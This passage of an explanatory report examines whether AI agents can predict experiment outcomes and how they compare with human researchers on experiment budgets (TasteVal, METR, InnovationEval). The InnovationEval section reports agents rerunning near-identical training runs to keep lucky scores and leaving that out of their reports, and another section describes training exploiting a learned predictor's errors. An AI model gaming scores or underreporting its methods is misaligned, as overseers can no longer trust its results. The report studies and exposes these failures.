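| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

Some predictions required little more than careful reading. In one task, which was to predict which requests for free pizza on an internet forum would succeed, one idea was to record whether the giver's username was known. This nearly reveals the answer, because a giver is known only if somebody gave a pizza. The score rose by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96σ, but Kimi K3 had predicted a fall. Both models mispredicted other results. For example, penalising large weights ten times as strongly in the dog-breed classifier raised the score by 1.00σ, while Opus 5.5 had predicted a fall of 1.29σ.

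Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on a task with tabular data to 0.02 on classifying leaves.

Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, but a forecaster who knew only whether the proposer had been asked for a better or a worse score would have been right at most about 74% of the time. The predictors were not told which had been requested, though they could sometimes have inferred it from the idea. Among the proposers, Fable 5.1 produced an improvement 88% of the time when asked for one, and Kimi K3 did so 52% of the time.

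The slope measures how much predictions changed with actual results. When the score improved by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2σ on average, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. But a well-calibrated forecaster with incomplete information would show the same pattern, because its best forecasts stay closer to the average than the outcomes do. Such a forecaster's slope would equal its R². At Opus 5.5's accuracy, that would be 0.49, and Opus 5.5's slope was higher.

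Dividing R² by the slope gives the actual change to expect for each 1σ of predicted change, which was about 0.8σ for Opus 5.5 and about 0.6σ for Kimi K3. When either model predicts a large gain, the actual gain is therefore likely to be somewhat smaller.

More reasoning helped only the three strongest models. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. R² barely changed for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Seeing the code changes also seemed to help the three strongest, though most of those differences were within the noise.

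Bansal and colleagues checked two possible sources of distortion in the results. In a separate test, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 implemented the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results differed by no more than 0.25σ, so an idea's outcome rarely depends on which model writes the code. The models also showed no sign of favouring their own ideas.

### Converting R² into trials

Suppose an agent has n ideas, ranks them by predicted gain and runs only the first. Its result depends on how good the best of n ideas is likely to be and how well the predictor can find it. Write mₙ for the average of the highest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. If actual gains and predictions both follow bell curves and have a correlation of √R², then

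expected gain of the top-ranked idea = √R² · mₙ

in standard deviations above the average idea. Someone who runs k ideas chosen at random and keeps the best can expect mₖ, so the prediction is worth the k trials for which mₖ = √R² · mₙ.

For 100 ideas, mₙ is 2.51. Opus 5.5's predictions have an R² of 0.49, so the idea it ranks first has an expected gain of √0.49 × 2.51 = 1.76 standard deviations. Testing 16 random ideas and keeping the best gives about the same expected gain, 1.77. Kimi K3's R² is 0.13, so its top-ranked idea has an expected gain of 0.90, about the same as the best of three random ideas.

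| R² | 10 ideas | 100 ideas | 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 (Opus 5.5, most reasoning) | 4 | 16 | 53 |
| 0.35 (Opus 5.5, least reasoning) | 3 | 9 | 22 |
| 0.13 (Kimi K3) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The table gives the number of blind trials needed to match one trial of the top-ranked idea. For a good predictor, this number grows when there are more ideas to choose from, but ten times as many ideas multiply it by only three or four.

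With 100 ideas and an R² of 0.49, ranking saves 15 trials, but the agent has to write 84 more ideas and judge all 100. If a trial costs 21 cents, as the five-minute runs in autoresearch do, the saving is about $3, or 3 cents per idea. Long reasoning by a frontier model could easily cost more. If a trial costs $600, the saving is $90 per idea, and even very long reasoning is worth paying for.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Most of the ideas Bansal and colleagues tested changed the score very little and a few changed it a lot, which doesn't fit a bell curve well. The formula also assumes the predictor is as reliable for the rare excellent ideas as for the rest. A hundred proposals from one language model may include many near-duplicates and so offer less choice than 100 independent ideas.

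In a real search, every idea is meant to be an improvement, so the ideas probably differ less in quality than those in a set where half were meant to fail. If the predictable part of the variation were half as large and the rest unchanged, R² would fall from 0.49 to 0.32, and the top-ranked of 100 ideas would be worth about 8 blind trials instead of 16. However, each idea was run only once, and random variation between runs lowers the measured R², so it may understate how well the models predict an idea's average effect.

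The same bell-curve assumption allows a rough comparison with tests that use pairs. A predictor with a given R² should choose the better of two ideas with probability

½ + arcsin(√R²) / π

An R² of 0.49 corresponds to 75%. Zheng and colleagues measured 61.5%, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.12, close to Kimi K3's. They used models from 2025 and different tasks, so the comparison shows only that the two studies are broadly consistent.

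### Giving the predictor past results

Bansal and colleagues gave their models no records of earlier experiments, but most laboratories have many. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records from nine research settings. Producing the records took 171,862 hours on H100 GPUs. Most are about training small language models, and the rest cover mathematics, coding and faster text generation. Each record describes a change to a standard recipe and the resulting gain or loss. The researchers put the records in Claude Opus 5's prompt and asked the model to predict the results of new changes.

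Giving the language model records from the same setting raised the average Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual gains from 0.506 to 0.774 across five settings. Under the bell-curve assumption, the top-ranked of 100 ideas would then be expected to match the best of about 26 blind trials, instead of the best of six or seven. The language model ranked changes better than two simple surrogates that used the same records.

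Records from other settings helped less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 across five settings for training small language models. The two surrogates reached only 0.36 and 0.25, because a change can help one recipe and hurt another. For example, one surrogate predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would improve Nanochat, a small open-source model, by 0.018 bits per byte, since similar changes had helped elsewhere. Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted that it would get worse by 0.035.

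Wang and colleagues then had the model choose three of 16 candidates. In OLMo3-100M, a setting for training small language models, three random choices fell short of the best candidate by 0.0132 bits per byte on average. The model's choices fell short by 0.0028 without records and by 0.0007 with them, so much of the benefit came from the model's prior knowledge. In the text-generation setting, both surrogates made better choices than the language model, even though the language model ranked the candidates better overall.

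In this study, adding records improved predictions much more than additional reasoning did. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89. Among 13 language models, the weakest with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62).

In simulated searches with eight rounds of three trials, 244 records from the same setting raised the final gain by 15.8%, and 244 records from other settings raised it by 11.6%. As with a surrogate's data, 244 records are worth having for a 24-trial search only if they already exist from earlier work or can be reused in many searches.

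### Running the experiment when confidence is low

A score alone doesn't help an agent repair a program that crashes. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter language model of the same name that predicts everything a program would print, including error messages, training logs and the validation score. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned it on 497,056 logged runs from 17 Kaggle tasks, and more than half of those runs had crashed.

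The predictor first names the type of error it expects, or "null" for a clean run, and the probability it assigns to that answer serves as its confidence. An agent uses it as follows:

1. The agent writes four candidate programs, and the predictor estimates the output of each.
2. The agent selects one, for example the program with the best predicted score, or a new one that combines ideas from several.
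3. If the predictor's confidence is below a threshold, the agent runs the program. Otherwise it treats the predicted output as real and continues from there.
4. The agent always runs a program whose predicted score would be a new best, and it never runs one that the predictor expects to exceed the time limit.

The threshold is 50% for a predicted clean run and, depending on the version, 56% or 83% for a predicted crash. The thresholds differ because a crashing program usually stops within seconds and returns the exact error message, while a working one may train for hours.

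On 1,700 new programs for the same tasks, the predicted output matched the real one 77.9% of the time, versus 41.1% for the best general-purpose model tested. The predicted validation score was within 5% of the true one in 78% of cases. Copying the score of the most similar logged program would have come that close in 56% of cases, so a good part of the accuracy comes from learning which scores are normal for each task. The predictor was worst at identifying programs that would run out of time.

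Ko and colleagues added MLE-World to AIDE in five versions and gave each search 12 hours. AIDE alone did better than 45.4% of human entrants on average. The five versions averaged 47.1% to 52.1% when they ran every selected program, and 48.3% to 55.4% when they skipped runs with confident predictions. Among the versions that skipped nothing, only one beat AIDE by more than two standard errors. The reduction in running time is clearer, since AIDE spent 9.9 hours per search running programs and the versions that skipped runs spent 4.8 to 6.2 hours. In a separate test, choosing which runs to skip by confidence took 19% less running time than choosing at random, with similar results.

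Even at one minute each, the half-million training runs would have taken about 8,300 hours to collect. Each search saves four or five hours, so it would take roughly 2,000 searches to recover that time. The method therefore suits organisations that already have logs of such runs. On three tasks left out of the training data, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which was still higher than the best general-purpose model's 42.1%.

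### Training a model on predicted results

A predictor can also help a language model learn to propose better experiments. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every proposal, and in AI research the natural reward is the measured gain. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of measuring it in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. A typical training programme has 25,600 proposals, from 100 updates with 32 research situations each and eight proposals per situation. If testing each proposal means training a 486-million-parameter model for 45 GPU-hours, the rewards alone would take 1,152,000 GPU-hours and cost over $16 million.

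The LM2LM method trains Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, to write proposals, using their predicted gains as the reward. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicts the gains, with real experimental records in its prompt. Qwen writes eight proposals for each situation, and training makes those with above-average predicted gains more likely. The reward also includes a small bonus for unusual approaches and a penalty for repeating earlier ones.

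The predictor started with 100 records. At three points during training, Lin and colleagues ran proposals that it rated highly and added the results to its prompt. By the end, they had used 200 real experiments to train on about 24,600 proposals.

They then tested each model with real runs on tasks left out of training. The figures below are for ordinary language models, which generate text one token at a time, and show the average gain over the standard recipe.

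| Proposer | Average gain (thousandths of a bit per byte) | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records in its prompt | 4.0 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in its prompt | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM | 17.1 | 39% |

The trained model's average gain was nearly three times that of GPT-6 Sol with records, but it did better in only 51.7% of test situations. Its higher average came from much larger gains in some situations. On diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once, it did better in 72% of situations. When Lin and colleagues excluded all data about one family of models from training, it still did better on that family than any other proposer they tested.

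Collecting the data and predictions for LM2LM cost $40,100, a third less than the $60,000 for 300 real records. Reinforcement learning raised the total to $56,100, which eliminates most of that saving but is still less than 1% of the $16 million for testing every proposal.

### When training exploits the predictor's errors

Lin and colleagues also trained a version with a fixed predictor that kept its original 100 records throughout. At step 16, this predictor ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time. By step 128 it was right only 37% of the time, worse than chance, because training had shifted the proposals towards ones it overrated.

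A small example shows how this happens. Suppose the model makes four kinds of proposal:

| Proposal | Predicted gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| B | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| C | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| D | +1.2 | −1.5 |

The predictor is exactly right about A, B and C but badly wrong about D. It ranks four of the six pairs correctly, or 67%. Training soon eliminates B and C because their predicted gains are low. That leaves A and D, which the predictor always ranks in the wrong order. Further training then replaces A with D, so predicted gains rise while real gains fall.

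One real trial of D would correct this error. Once its result was added to the records, the predicted gain for D would drop below that for A, and training would shift back towards A. Testing B or C would only confirm what the predictor already had right and leave the error uncorrected. This is why LM2LM tests the proposals with the highest predicted gains.

Similarly, on Nanochat, the predictor estimated that one change to the optimiser would gain 0.7 to 1.25 on the reward scale, but the real result was −1.46. With fixed records, the share of proposals that used this change grew from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the other version, the first round of real trials included the change, and its share fell to 8%.

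The version with periodic trials still ranked 61% of pairs correctly at step 128. This accuracy is modest, but reinforcement learning can average over thousands of comparisons as long as the errors aren't consistently biased in one direction. Testing randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones reduced the average gain from 17.1 to 10.8. Surprisingly, this was worse than adding 100 random records before training and none later, which gave 14.8. Lin and colleagues suggest that random trials can add misleading records, but chance may explain part of the difference.

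Ranking 100 ideas once carries a milder form of the same risk, because the top-ranked idea is more likely than the others to be overrated by the predictor. The error then wastes one trial. In training, the error stays hidden unless somebody runs the experiment, and each update makes the overrated proposal more common. MLE-World similarly guards against overrated programs by always running a program with a new best predicted score, so none can become the final entry without a real score.

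## AI agents and human researchers on equal experiment budgets

A research agent that can predict results should learn more from the trials it runs. The most direct check is to give agents and human experts the same problem and the same budget for experiments. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested both on seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits. METR (2026), which published the test, notes that agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. But the agents and the people all wrote their own code, so a high score could come from fast programming as well as from a good choice of experiments.

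### Eight tasks and 24 experts

Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to measure only experimental taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from their results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and isn't told whether a person or a model proposed the experiments. One monitoring program rejects experiment descriptions so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions, and another checks that the agent's reports contain no research advice.

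The eight tasks include selecting training data, training small language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no solutions end up in a model's training data, but they published one that they didn't use. In that task, the researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a 33.5-million-parameter language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average prediction error across the nine languages.

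Every language counts equally, although the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first experiment gives each language the same share, about 55.5 million tokens, which means repeating the Zulu text four or five times. Later experiments could test whether this much repetition does harm, or whether removing cookie notices and spam helps. The researcher sees each submission's score on validation data, but the final result comes from hidden test data.

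The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same 40 H100-hours as the models. The experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline. Each model had six runs per task, and its result is the average of all of them. Comparing a model's average with the best of about three people is a stricter test than comparing it with a typical expert.

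### Working out the compute multiplier

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of the weaker one. Suppose an expert needs all 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that a model reaches after 20. Then

compute multiplier = expert's compute / model's compute = 40 / 20 = 2

and the model needs half the experiment compute for the same result. If instead the expert takes only 10 hours to reach the score on which the model finishes after 40, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

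A model's overall figure is the geometric mean of its multipliers across runs and tasks, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. The arithmetic mean would be about 2.1, which would make the model look about twice as efficient as the expert.

Comparing a model directly with the experts fails when the model is much weaker or stronger than they are. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references is closest in release date: GPT-4, the expert baseline or Claude Opus 5.0. They then convert the result into expert units, using models that can be measured against both of two neighbouring references. The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from this conversion, which assumes that the ratio between two references on a task is the same at every score.

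| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
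| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

In the last column, 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the expert's result. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude from task to task, and there are only eight tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of them. Scoring all models on the other seven gives Opus 5.5 a multiplier of 2.25, so the refusal makes little difference.

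### Why final scores grew more slowly

From GPT-4 until the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the compute multiplier of leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7–5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis with many variations, such as leaving out the two newest models. In every variation, at least 82% of the resampled data sets still showed a change in growth rate.

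Final scores doubled every 14.6 months (8.4–29.8) over the whole period, with no significant change of pace. The two trends differ because progress within a run slows down. Suppose an expert's score is 0.9 after 20 GPU-hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that stays 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 GPU-hours, a multiplier of 2, but finishes only 10% higher. Where the curve is flat, a small lead in score takes a lot of compute to match, as it did on the Heilbronn problem.

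The multiplier is therefore the right figure for a laboratory that wants to reach a known standard with less compute, while the final score is the right one for a laboratory that wants the best result from a fixed budget. Opus 5.5's final scores were 14% better than the experts', a much smaller advantage than its multiplier suggests. Forecasts of AI progress that use the multiplier also depend on its fast growth continuing outside these eight tasks.

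### How models and experts spent their GPU time

Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run and the experts about 49. Models often put several training runs into one experiment, so these counts don't mean that Opus 5.5 needed half as many trials. Jaffe and Sherburn describe Fable 5.1 doing this, while the experts typically changed one thing at a time. An experiment that contains several training runs is harder to abandon partway. The experts cancelled about five experiments per run, compared with fewer than two for Opus 5.5.

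Models were also worse at judging whether a gain was real. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, whereas the strongest experts measured at the start how much results varied between runs. But recent models keep making progress for longer. After 30 GPU-hours, Fable 5.1 still improved its solution in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 mostly tuned the settings of their first working solution.

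More reasoning was associated with better use of GPU time. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. The version that had to keep writing while its experiments ran often recorded numerical predictions and early-stopping conditions beforehand. Smith's agent, which used a weaker model, also wrote predictions but showed no visible benefit, so writing predictions may not be enough to explain the apparent advantage of the version that kept writing.

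A researcher who never sees the code may miss useful details, so separating the researcher from the coding agent could have held models back. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when the roles were separate. The single agent did about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often.

### Predicting scores within a run

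Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict the results of these experiments. They took 1,173 experiments from four tasks and gave each model the description, together with the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores. The measure of error was

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier consecutive scores

If scores have been changing by 0.04 per experiment and the prediction is wrong by 0.01, the scaled error is 0.25. They capped the scaled errors at 2 and averaged them.

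Predicting that the next score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have some error, because scores vary from run to run. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated that this noise alone accounts for an error of at least 0.211. Models have an error of about 0.41, halfway between the two figures. But predicting the best score so far is a better simple rule, with an error of 0.561, and models have closed only a little over 40% of the distance from there to 0.211.

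Prediction error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. At that pace, better prediction is unlikely to be the main reason the compute multiplier has been doubling every three months.

### Hiding the score

In the ordinary tasks, the validation score reliably predicts the final result. Research projects often lack such a measure, so Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks without the validation data or the scoring rule. The researcher knew only that a hidden score existed. On these versions, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

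Without a visible score, Opus 5.0 kept 49% of its multiplier, but the 95% interval runs from 19% to 104%, so the four tasks can't rule out that hiding the score had no effect. The experts could see their scores, so the figure of 0.54 probably understates how well the model would compare with them under equal conditions.

Both models built their own evaluation data in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and scores on that part often predicted the final result poorly.

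### Combinations of known methods

Jaffe and Sherburn used Claude Fable 5.0, with web search, to classify 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. The classes were:

- tuned, for a known recipe with adjusted settings
- composed, for a new combination of known components
- modified, for a structural change to a known component
- invented, for a component that does not exist in the literature

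None of the 540 was an invention, and neither was any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient tenth of runs. Most submissions were combinations in runs with a multiplier of at least 0.5 and tuned recipes in runs below that.

The experts didn't invent anything either, so this isn't evidence of a weakness specific to the models. Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. A researcher with 40 GPU-hours can evidently do very well on these tasks by combining published methods. TasteVal therefore provides little evidence about whether agents or human researchers would do better at a problem that needs a new method.

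Jaffe and Sherburn give several other reasons for caution. Their tasks may make the models look better than they would in a leading laboratory. Each task needs only one GPU, and scoring typically takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. Nobody has to coordinate with other researchers or decide which problem is worth solving. But the comparison may also understate the models' ability, since Jaffe and Sherburn put limited effort into improving the software around them.

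An expert's run cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary. For the same money, a laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result. But those runs would use 1,280 GPU-hours instead of the expert's 40, so equal spending does not mean equal experiment budgets.

### Where agents stop being cheaper than people

*Expenditure Horizon*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues at METR, compares agents with human researchers by total spending. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

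METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes over 82 successive records. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records, which saved 9.8% in total, took about 140 hours of work. From this and other evidence, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took 16 hours of work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

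Six models then started from record 78, each with 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs. Opus 4.8 achieved a real speed-up of about 1.5%, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300.

The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from these two models good enough to adopt, though many were minor changes to settings. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data, which the model found by studying the timing of each step in its logs.

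METR explains the crossing with what it calls an apple-picking model. Agents can find only some kinds of improvement. They find those cheaply and then run out, so a second $1,000 buys much less improvement than the first. People are slower at the start but can keep finding improvements.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of labour, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon grows to $14,400. The higher figure is possible because the estimate leaves out much of the contributors' reading and thinking. One contributor estimated that he did about 500 hours of background work in a year.

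METR's data also allow a rough estimate of the sample-efficiency gap. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs and set 25 records between them, or about $280 per record. Based on the average gain of their six sampled records, they spent about $170 on experiments per 1% gain. Experiments made up 70–90% of agents' total costs in most runs. At that share, Opus 4.8 had spent around $2,000 on experiments per 1% gain when it reached its horizon, over ten times as much as the contributors. METR attributes the gap partly to its own set-up, which gave agents constant access to all 32 GPUs and so little reason to save compute.

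On TasteVal, where GPU time was scarce, the same model was nearly as efficient as the best experts. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR's runs did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. On the four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted spending, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than people for less money, and people did not overtake it within the budgets plotted.

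### Matching a published invention

InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI, sets a much harder standard. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to develop a new method of post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on text. The human standard was SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the TasteVal budget.

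On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training considerably. At similar training times, and without the gains from repeated runs, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying existing methods. Fable 5's method achieved no gain.

Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. By contrast, Jaffe and Sherburn audited the four leading models' official submissions on TasteVal and found no rule-breaking. This may be partly because a hidden test set decides the final score there, so a lucky validation score helps less.

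Newer models that probably knew SDPO from their training data also fell short of its performance. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a method based on part of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also failed to match the original result when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. The agents therefore had trouble making the idea work even when they had it.

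This test uses a single, successful human method. Many human projects produce nothing as good, so an agent could fail the test and still match a typical researcher.

### Open research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the numerical target. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for language-model calls and separate GPU credits. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers, a method that Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluation.

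The reviewers gave scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' ability to run hundreds of GPU-hours of experiments without help, but the agents' conclusions were weak. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial datasets, and dropped it within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tested six statistics, found none useful, and concluded that no useful signal existed.

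Agents that give up on ideas after small tests will discard some good ones. In the noisy version of the 20-choice problem, testing each choice only once led to wrong judgments about roughly a quarter of them. An agent that starts with its best idea and rejects ideas this easily will tend to end up with a weak one.

The agents had enough money to continue. They spent $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. Their own automated reviews never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same problems as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing their approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

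Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less receptive to a different approach. But the scores of 1 and 2 were so low that bias probably didn't change the verdict.

### Why the results differ

The four studies tested different models against different human standards. The last column gives each model's compute multiplier on TasteVal, where one exists.

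| Study | Feedback during the work | Human standard | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Reliable score | Best of two or more experts | Opus 5.5 (2.30) and others |
| METR | Noisy training time | Labour cost of further records | Opus 4.8 (0.84), GPT-5.5 (0.47) and others |
| Owen and Bye | Noisy score | One successful published method | GPT-5.6 Sol (0.59), Fable 5 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Written reviews | Conference paper | Opus 4.8 (0.84), GPT-5.6 Sol (0.59) |

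Part of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. Neither METR nor Kirgis and colleagues tested a model that scored above 1 on TasteVal. But newer models alone would not remove the difference, because Astra and Fable 5.1 scored above 1 and still fell short of SDPO, even though they apparently knew how it worked.

Agents do much better when a task has a clear score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their agents outperformed human researchers at the measurable task of training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 agent runs on a version of the NanoGPT contest, and Kirgis and colleagues note that these agents beat the company's human baseline. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations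 expect fast progress on tasks like these but doubt that it will extend to research as a whole. They acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate.

But the agents in InnovationEval also had scores to work with, so the lack of a clear target can't be the whole explanation. Unlike TasteVal, InnovationEval required a new method. Experts and models both succeeded on TasteVal by combining known methods, which suits language models because they are trained on so much of the literature. That approach was not enough to pass InnovationEval or the shadow evaluations.

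The amount of earlier work on a problem matters too. TasteVal's tasks were new, so anyone who applied standard methods well could still make large improvements. By record 78 of the NanoGPT contest, people had already found most of the large improvements, and the remaining gains of about 1% were close to the noise. METR had to run promising programs more than 40 times to confirm their gains. An agent that rarely repeats its experiments will often be misled by gains this small, though it loses little when gains are large.

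These explanations lead to different predictions, some of which would be easy to test. If the age of the models is the main reason, Opus 5.5 should do much better than Opus 4.8 starting from record 78. If the main reason is the clear score, hiding it should lower models' performance more than people's. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts never attempted the versions of TasteVal without a visible score, so nobody yet knows how much worse they would do.

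## Whether reasoning can replace experiment compute

On small problems with a clear score, the best agents already match or beat expert researchers who have the same experiment compute. If a laboratory could have as much thinking of that quality as it wanted while its stock of chips stayed the same, AI research might speed up enormously, or the extra researchers might mostly wait for experiments to finish. Economists study this kind of question with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields.

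### A hundred times as much thinking

The usual formula has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [½ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research output, K is experiment compute and L is research labour by people or AI systems. The two halves are the weights on K and L, which could be unequal. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of labour to compute by σ%. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

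At σ = 0.5 the formula reduces to

F = 1 / (½/K + ½/L)

which also describes a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on running experiments, one after the other. With K and L both at 1, F is 1. A hundredfold rise in L cuts the thinking time from 0.5 to 0.005, but the experiments still take 0.5, so output rises only to 1/0.505 = 1.98. Even unlimited labour could not raise it above 2. At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(K·L), and the same hundredfold rise in labour multiplies output by ten.

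| σ | Output with twice the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | no limit |

A laboratory that doubled its research staff would have trouble telling these cases apart, since output would rise by 33% at one extreme and 46% at the other. The difference becomes clear only when labour grows many times over while compute stays fixed, and no AI company has been in that position.

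### Better experiments as extra compute

The hundredfold rise in the example means a hundred times as many researchers of the same quality. A better researcher can also reach the same result with fewer experiments, which is what the compute multiplier measures. If T is that multiplier, then T·K replaces K:

F = 1 / (½/(T·K) + ½/L)

With 100 times the labour, output is 3.9 if T is 2 and 100 if T is 100. The ceiling on output is now 2T, so it rises as fast as the researchers improve. Laboratories still need more labour as well as a higher T. If T is 100 and labour stays at 1, output is only 1.98, because thinking is now the slow part of the project.

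Much of the dispute depends on whether a forecaster models the same AI system as more L or as a higher T. At σ = 0.5, a forecaster who treats AI systems as extra staff will conclude that a fixed stock of chips soon stops the acceleration, but one who treats them as better researchers can reject that conclusion without disputing σ. Existing measurements don't cleanly separate the two, since more thinking also raised Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier in TasteVal.

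In the 20-choice problem, T can't rise much above 26, because blind mutation takes about 130 trials and the theoretical minimum is five.

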